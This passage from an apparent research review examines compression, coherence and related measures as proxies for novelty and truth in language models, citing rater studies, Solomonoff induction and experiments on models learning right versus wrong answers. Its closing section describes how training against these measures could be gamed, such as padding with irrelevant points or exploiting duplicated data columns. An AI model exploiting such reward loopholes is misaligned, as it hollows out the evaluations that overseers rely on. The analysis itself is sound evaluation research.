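Suppose two proofs each use two families, all with a weight of 1. The families in the first proof have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, so its score is 3 bits. Those in the second have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/64, so its score is 7 bits, and the program ranks it as more novel.

Somani paid four topologists $1,500 each to compare pairs of proofs and say which took the less standard route. After seeing the results, Somani excluded one who had spent a median of about seven seconds per comparison and had often contradicted earlier answers. The other three were unanimous on 49 of the 76 pairs, and their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.52. They agreed far more often than they would have by chance, but many pairs had no clear answer.

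PriorProof matched the majority on 53 of the 76 pairs, or 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 79%. It matched the majority on 11 of the 12 contrasts that Somani had selected by hand and on 66% of the other 64 pairs.

Based on how often the raters agreed with each other, a fourth rater of the same skill would match the majority about 83% of the time, if the raters' mistakes were independent and all pairs were equally hard. PriorProof, at 70%, seems to fall short of this. The best of four set-ups with a model judge matched the majority 79% of the time, though its lead over PriorProof could be due to chance.

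PriorProof lets anyone see which ingredients raised a score. A larger difference between two scores may also make the ranking more trustworthy. The program matched the majority on 16 of the 19 pairs with the largest differences and 12 of the 19 with the smallest, but these samples are small and agreement did not rise steadily between the extremes. Somani advises against using the score as a training reward, because an unnecessary detour through rare results could raise a proof's score. The score would also miss a new combination of familiar ingredients.

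### The choice of compressor

Every measure based on compression or surprisal needs a reference, such as gzip, a particular language model or an earlier version of a library. A text is compressible only relative to that reference. Two sensible references can therefore rank the same texts differently, as these compression rates from Tan and colleagues show:

| Reference model | Encyclopedia articles not in English | Biology preprints |
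|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.09% | 6.43% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 7.49% | 6.43% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 18.95% | 9.00% |

Gemma compresses the encyclopedia articles better than the biology papers, and Qwen does the opposite. All three models processed the same samples, so length can't explain the reversal. The models were presumably trained on different amounts of non-English text. "More predictable" only has meaning relative to a particular predictor, so neither order is the true one.

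The choice of measure also affects comparisons of human and machine writing. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) measured 200 texts with gzip and GPT-2. Gzip shrank the human texts to 54.1% of their original size and the machine texts to 58.7%, so by that measure the human texts were more repetitive. But the machine texts were more predictable for GPT-2, with an average perplexity of 30.2, against 40.0 for the human texts. Creanga and Dinu suggest that language models choose safe continuations while drawing on a wider vocabulary than people do.

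Length may be part of the explanation. Creanga and Dinu don't report controlling for it, and the human texts in their wider sample were probably longer, since they contained more verbs on average (61.6 against 50.2). Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, compared human and machine texts of 466 to 489 words and got the opposite result, with gzip compressing the machine texts more. The gap grew after about 20 sentences. The two studies also used different models to write the texts, which may also contribute to the disagreement. An evaluator who reports a compression figure should at least name the compressor and give the text lengths.

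Even with a fixed reference and equal lengths, these measures leave out most of what readers care about. Hadad and colleagues also compressed documents of randomly chosen words, which shrank much less than human or machine writing. Rewarding low compressibility alone would therefore favour nonsense, rewarding high compressibility would favour endless repetition, and no fixed target in between would ensure that a text is relevant, clear or important. Hadad and colleagues warn against treating compression as a measure of quality or truthfulness.

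Repetition can also be useful. A manual may repeat a warning at each dangerous step, and a long proof may restate its goal so that readers don't lose track. gzip can't distinguish such repetition from padding. ProofRank's shortening ratio comes closer to measuring what readers mean by padding, but it depends on a language model's judgement of what a reader can do without.

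## Whether compressibility and coherence indicate truth

A short account or a perfectly coherent set of beliefs can still be false. Supporters of compression and coherence measures therefore rely on a more general argument, that simple explanations fitting a lot of evidence tend to predict well. Whether this argument applies to language models depends on what the models learn from.

### The argument from simplicity

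Ray Solomonoff gave the argument a mathematical form in 1964. Imagine a predictor that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. It gives a hypothesis $h$ a starting weight of $2^{-K(h)}$, where $K(h)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the hypothesis's predictions. Each extra bit halves the weight. The probability that the predictor gives to a body of data $x$ is the weighted sum

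$$M(x)=\sum_h 2^{-K(h)}P_h(x).$$

If the data really came from hypothesis $t$, the sum is at least as large as the term for $t$ alone, so

$$-\log_2 M(x)\le-\log_2 P_t(x)+K(t).$$

The predictor's code length is at most $K(t)$ bits longer than that of someone who knew the truth from the start, however much data arrives. If $t$ takes 1,000 bits to write down, the predictor uses at most 0.001 extra bits per observation on average over a million observations.

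Nobody can run this predictor, because $K$ can't be computed in general. Minimum description length is the practical version, and it also guards against overfitting. Suppose a 50-bit rule correctly predicts 990 of 1,000 yes-or-no observations. Given the rule, recording the observations takes about 81 bits, for a total of 131, compared with 1,000 bits without it. A longer rule that also lists the ten exceptions removes the need for those 81 bits but takes about 78 more bits to specify where the exceptions are, so the total barely falls.

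Solomonoff's guarantee covers only the data the predictor receives. A predictor that receives what people wrote about planets, rather than observations of them, will learn to predict what people write, including their mistakes.

Language models learn mostly from what people write, yet those that compress text better also score higher on tests. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* measured how many bits per character 31 models needed to compress recently collected web pages, code and mathematics papers. The correlation between bits per character and average score on 12 benchmarks was −0.93. For programming, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) found a logarithmic rather than linear relation, but better compressors still scored higher. The link was much weaker when the text didn't match the benchmark, such as when models compressed web pages but were tested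 on mathematics.

These results rank models rather than individual claims. They also exclude the chatbots that people rate, because fine-tuned models no longer predict arbitrary text well. A direct test has to compare true and false answers to the same question within one model.

### Right and wrong answers to the same problems

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Some wrong solutions contained a random error, such as simplifying $6x+15-4x$ to $2x+11$. Others followed one false rule throughout, such as $a(b+c)=ab+c$. A coherent false rule is about as easy to describe as the true one, while random errors have to be memorised one by one. If each problem has 12 possible errors, recording which one occurred takes about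 3.6 bits per problem, or nearly 18,000 bits for all 5,000.

The usual test would compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. Krestnikov points out that this is unfair when errors can take many forms. A model that gives half its probability to the correct answer and spreads the rest evenly over 12 errors gives each error only about 4%. The correct answer wins every comparison, even though the model considers an error just as likely as the truth. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the errors that the program generating them could have produced. If the correct answer has probability $c$ and the possible errors have probabilities $f_1,\dots,f_n$, the truth's share is

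$$\frac{c}{c+f_1+\dots+f_n}.$$

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50%, whatever the number of possible errors. The results were:

| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against a coherent false rule | The same, with answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
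| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

The largest model preferred the truth to random errors, but only modestly. Under the single-error comparison, its share would have been 77.6%. Small models give a lot of probability to answers they have never seen, so the smaller models' low shares don't mean that they preferred falsehood. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct answers a share of only 64.1%, even though it had been trained on no false answers. On a second collection of problems, where each appeared with either a right or a wrong solution, the preference was already present at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

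No model favored the truth over the coherent false rule. The shares just below 50% arose mainly because the false answers were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. The same contrast appeared in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the truth's share was 54% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against a coherent rule.

The preference against random errors persisted even when the errors outnumbered the correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied frequencies would give the truth 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%. When the errors followed a coherent rule, the model preferred the more frequent answer. It preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

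Popular misconceptions are more like the false rule than the random errors, because many people repeat the same one. Prediction can filter out scattered mistakes, such as a date that careless writers each get wrong differently, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to filter out a mistake that writers share.

### The withdrawn explanation

The first version of Krestnikov's paper presented compression as the cause of the preference. If that were right, the preference for the truth should be stronger when the competing false system takes more bits to describe. Krestnikov tested this in two ways and now counts both tests as failures.

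One test used several false rules and picked one at random for each problem, so the choice of rule also had to be recorded. Going from one false rule to two raised the true answer's success rate in single-error comparisons from 47% to 79%, which had looked like strong support. But the true answer's share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The apparent gain came entirely from splitting the false answers' probability between two forms.

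The other test kept a single false rule and varied how many constants it had to store. With 1, 4, 16 and 64 constants, the truth's share in the largest model was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so longer rules did not lose more. (An ideal compressor might not have expected much of a rise either. If each constant is one of 18 possible values, 64 of them take about 270 bits, or a fifth of a bit for each of the 1,300 or so problems that Krestnikov scored.)

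The version with one constant is also an exception. Its false rule is coherent, yet the truth's share was above 50% at every model size. This may be partly because the rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no measurements that explain the result.

A further experiment suggests that predictability matters more than the length of the rule. Every false answer in this experiment was a product plus an offset, and only the way the training data picked the offset varied. In a model with 474 million parameters, the truth's share was 54.9% when the offset was random and 43.4% when it depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern the model could learn. The correct answer was still more probable than the false answer that the digit selected, by 65% to 35%. Krestnikov can't tell whether the lower share reflects a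 shift toward the false system or less confidence in the correct answer.

Compression is still a possible explanation, since an error that a model can predict also takes fewer bits to store. Krestnikov now treats compression as an interpretation that motivated the work, not a demonstrated mechanism, and makes no claims about commercial models.

### A science program's audit of its discoveries

Learning from measurements of nature avoids the problem of learning from what people say. Mao and Zou (2026), in *Minimum Description Length Unsupervisedly Separates Law-Grade from Statistical-Grade Knowledge*, studied a program, not a language model, that searches public scientific data for formulas linking one variable to another. The program had accepted 252 relations because they predicted data it had set aside, and its written charter described compression as the single value behind all its knowledge.

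In October 2026 Mao and Zou checked that description. For each relation, they divided the number of bits needed to record the data without the formula by the number needed with it, counting the bits for the formula itself. A ratio of 1 means the formula saves nothing. Of the 252 relations, 216 had a ratio of 1 or less. The program's best learned predictor, which estimates part of a protein's structure from its sequence, explained 54% of the variance in new data but had a ratio of only 1.004.

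The low ratio comes largely from the accounting. Mao and Zou record every value to a millionth of a standard deviation, which takes about 22 bits. A predictor that explains a share $R^2$ of the variance saves

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-R^2}$$

bits per value, or about 0.56 bits for the protein predictor, before subtracting the cost of describing it. Recording values to a hundredth of a standard deviation would take about 9 bits, and the same saving would be a larger fraction of the total. Mao and Zou reply that finer recording only widens the gap between exact relations and approximate ones. That supports using the ratio to find exact relations, but it doesn't make 1.004 a measure of how much the protein predictor knows.

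The eight top-ranked relations, all with ratios above 1.5, were well-known physical laws or identities that Mao and Zou had labelled before ranking. Four were the vis-viva equation, which links a planet's speed to its distance from the sun, and two were forms of the formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen. However, the vis-viva equation's ratio ranged from 4.62 for Mercury to 1.22 for Uranus. The equation is equally true of both planets, so the ratio can't measure how true a relation is. Mao and Zou acknowledge that a real law observed through noisy measurements would look like a mere statistical regularity.

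The audit also contained no relations known to be false, since every one had already passed a test on new data. The ranking therefore separated exact relations from approximate ones, not true ones from false ones. A good weather forecast would presumably rank near the bottom because it is approximate.

### Whether the direct measures agree

If compression, coherence and the other direct measures all detected the same underlying attention to truth, a model that improved on one should usually improve on the others. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tested this. It is part of *Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, a series of posts based on a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety researchers.

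The post distinguishes truth-seeking from honesty with an imaginary chatbot from 1543, trained on church texts and asked about Copernicus. If it thinks Copernicus is probably right but denies it to please a clergyman, it is dishonest. If it rejects Copernicus because the Pope does, it is honest but not truth-seeking. A truth-seeking chatbot would weigh the Pope's view against astronomical observations, and might come to doubt what it was taught.

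Since this is hard to measure directly, the study lists seven ways of failing at it:

| Failure | Proposed measure | What the study checked the measure against |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail | A model judge that uses debate | Human labels |
| Avoiding offence at the cost of the evidence | The same judge | Human labels |
| Repeating common wisdom | The same judge | Human labels |
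| Confirmation bias | The Martingale Score | Accuracy on forecasts and paper reviews |
| Reasoning that bends toward the user's opinion | The fall in accuracy when a user favours a wrong answer | Known answers |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Mutual predictability, extended to free text | Models' ratings on LMArena |
| Vague claims with no predictive value | How much an answer helps another model predict web search results | Models' ratings on LMArena |

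The first six measures showed some promise, but the last failed. Which answers it scored as useful depended on the predictor model, and its scores did not correlate with LMArena ratings. This may be because an answer can make the wording of a search result easier to predict without containing any information about the result's subject.

The measures that did work mostly did not improve together. When the researchers trained a model on one measure and tested it on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. Only two combinations gave a clear benefit. Training for consistency on conceptual questions reduced concealed confusion, and training for accuracy on forecasts made the forecasts more consistent.

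The second result is to be expected, since true answers have to be consistent with one another. But answers can be consistent and still false, and no training set-up in the comparison across measures improved accuracy on forecasts.

The post concludes that truth-seeking is a cluster of loosely related abilities and that developers need to use several measures at once. Weak transfer could also mean that some of the measures are poor. The study is presented as preliminary, and its figures aren't enough to fully distinguish between the two explanations.

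### Ratings as the test of their replacements

The evidence for four of the six promising measures comes from human labels or LMArena ratings. This is circular if a direct measure is meant to detect what raters miss. Such a measure adds information mainly where it disagrees with the raters, and in those cases their ratings can't settle which is right.

The debate-based judge's scores had a correlation of 0.595 with human labels, the best result among about a dozen designs. Even a correlation of this size is compatible with having no connection to the truth. If a measure has correlation $a$ with ratings, and ratings have correlation $b$ with the truth, then the measure's correlation with the truth can lie anywhere between

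$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\quad\text{and}\quad ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both 0.6, the range runs from −0.28 to 1. The measure could be a perfect guide to truth, or it could match the raters only because of their taste in style and be slightly misleading about truth.

The study partly addresses this. The link between mutual predictability and LMArena ratings remained after the researchers accounted for response length and style and for differences between questions. This rules out the most obvious shared biases as explanations, but not others, such as a common preference for familiar opinions.

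The failed measure is the best illustration of the circularity. Its lack of correlation with LMArena ratings counts against it only if voters reward predictive value, and they may not. The disagreement between predictor models is much better evidence that the measure failed, because it doesn't depend on votes.

Supporters of direct measures can reply that forecasting gives them an independent check, because events don't depend on what raters like. Models with more confirmation bias, as measured by the Martingale Score, made worse forecasts. On some of the consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues developed, more consistent forecasters also had better Brier scores. The supporters are right about these measures on these questions, and the forecasting results are stronger evidence than any correlation with votes.

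It is less certain whether the check works outside forecasting. The study compared system prompts (standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour) and found no correlation between how much each helped with forecasting and how much it helped with judging academic papers. A measure that does well on forecasts may therefore not indicate accuracy elsewhere. The evidence isn't conclusive, because noise in acceptance decisions could hide a real connection. The forecasters were also weak, with Brier scores from 0.20 to 0.27, where lower is better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, and the human crowd scored 0.15.

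### What training on each measure would reward

A measure that works as a test may stop working once a model trains against it. With compression, the effect can be calculated. Suppose the reward is the log probability of an answer under the starting model, which is highest for answers with the shortest code. The formula for typicality bias then applies exactly, and training raises every probability to a power $\gamma$ above 1 before rescaling. With $\gamma=3$ and Krestnikov's shares as the starting point:

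| Wrong answers | Truth, before | Truth, after |
|---|---|---|
| 12 equally likely random errors | 59.0% | 99.8% |
| One coherent false rule | 48.8% | 46.4% |
| One coherent false rule that is more common than the truth | 40.0% | 22.9% |

Scattered errors almost disappear because each is improbable, while a shared error persists or grows. Krestnikov's models behaved in roughly this way when they wrote answers by always choosing the most likely next token, which is close to the extreme case of a very large $\gamma$. At 86 million parameters, the model trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, and the one trained with the coherent rule solved 35.5%.

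If the science program were rewarded for its compression ratio, it could earn a high reward by finding columns of data that record the same quantity twice. The third-highest ratio in Mao and Zou's audit, 3.02, belonged to an identity between two such columns.

Training for coherence should favour whichever system of answers already dominates. A few answers that follow the false rule $a(b+c)=ab+c$ make the next one easy to predict, so using that rule consistently would produce about as much mutual predictability as using the true one. To increase this kind of consistency, the truth-seeking study had a model answer a set of questions separately, then repeatedly rewrite each answer with all the other questions and answers in view. This made the model less inclined to put acceptability before evidence, and more rounds seemed to help further. However, the study measured this improvement with the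 model judge, whose agreement with people may not hold under optimisation either.

For open-ended questions, the researchers also rewarded what they call reasoning coverage, which is the share of the considerations in a human-written answer that the model also mentioned. The model loses nothing for reaching a different conclusion or for adding points the human missed, so poor human answers do limited harm. It also loses nothing for adding irrelevant points, so a response that mentions all five considerations in a human answer gets full marks even if it includes 50 irrelevant ones. Training produced large improvements on other subjects and other measures, mostly because the model learned to reason at much greater length. The researchers' impression was that it became better at thinking of considerations but not obviously better at judging them.

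The Brier score was the safest of the training targets tested, because it is strictly proper. Training on it improved both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, whereas training a model to imitate example forecasts made calibration worse. Brier training also reduced the tendency to put acceptability first. But it needs questions with known outcomes, and it did not combine well with the coverage reward. The researchers had expected the best results from a model that first learned to find more considerations and then to weigh them, but it did poorly.
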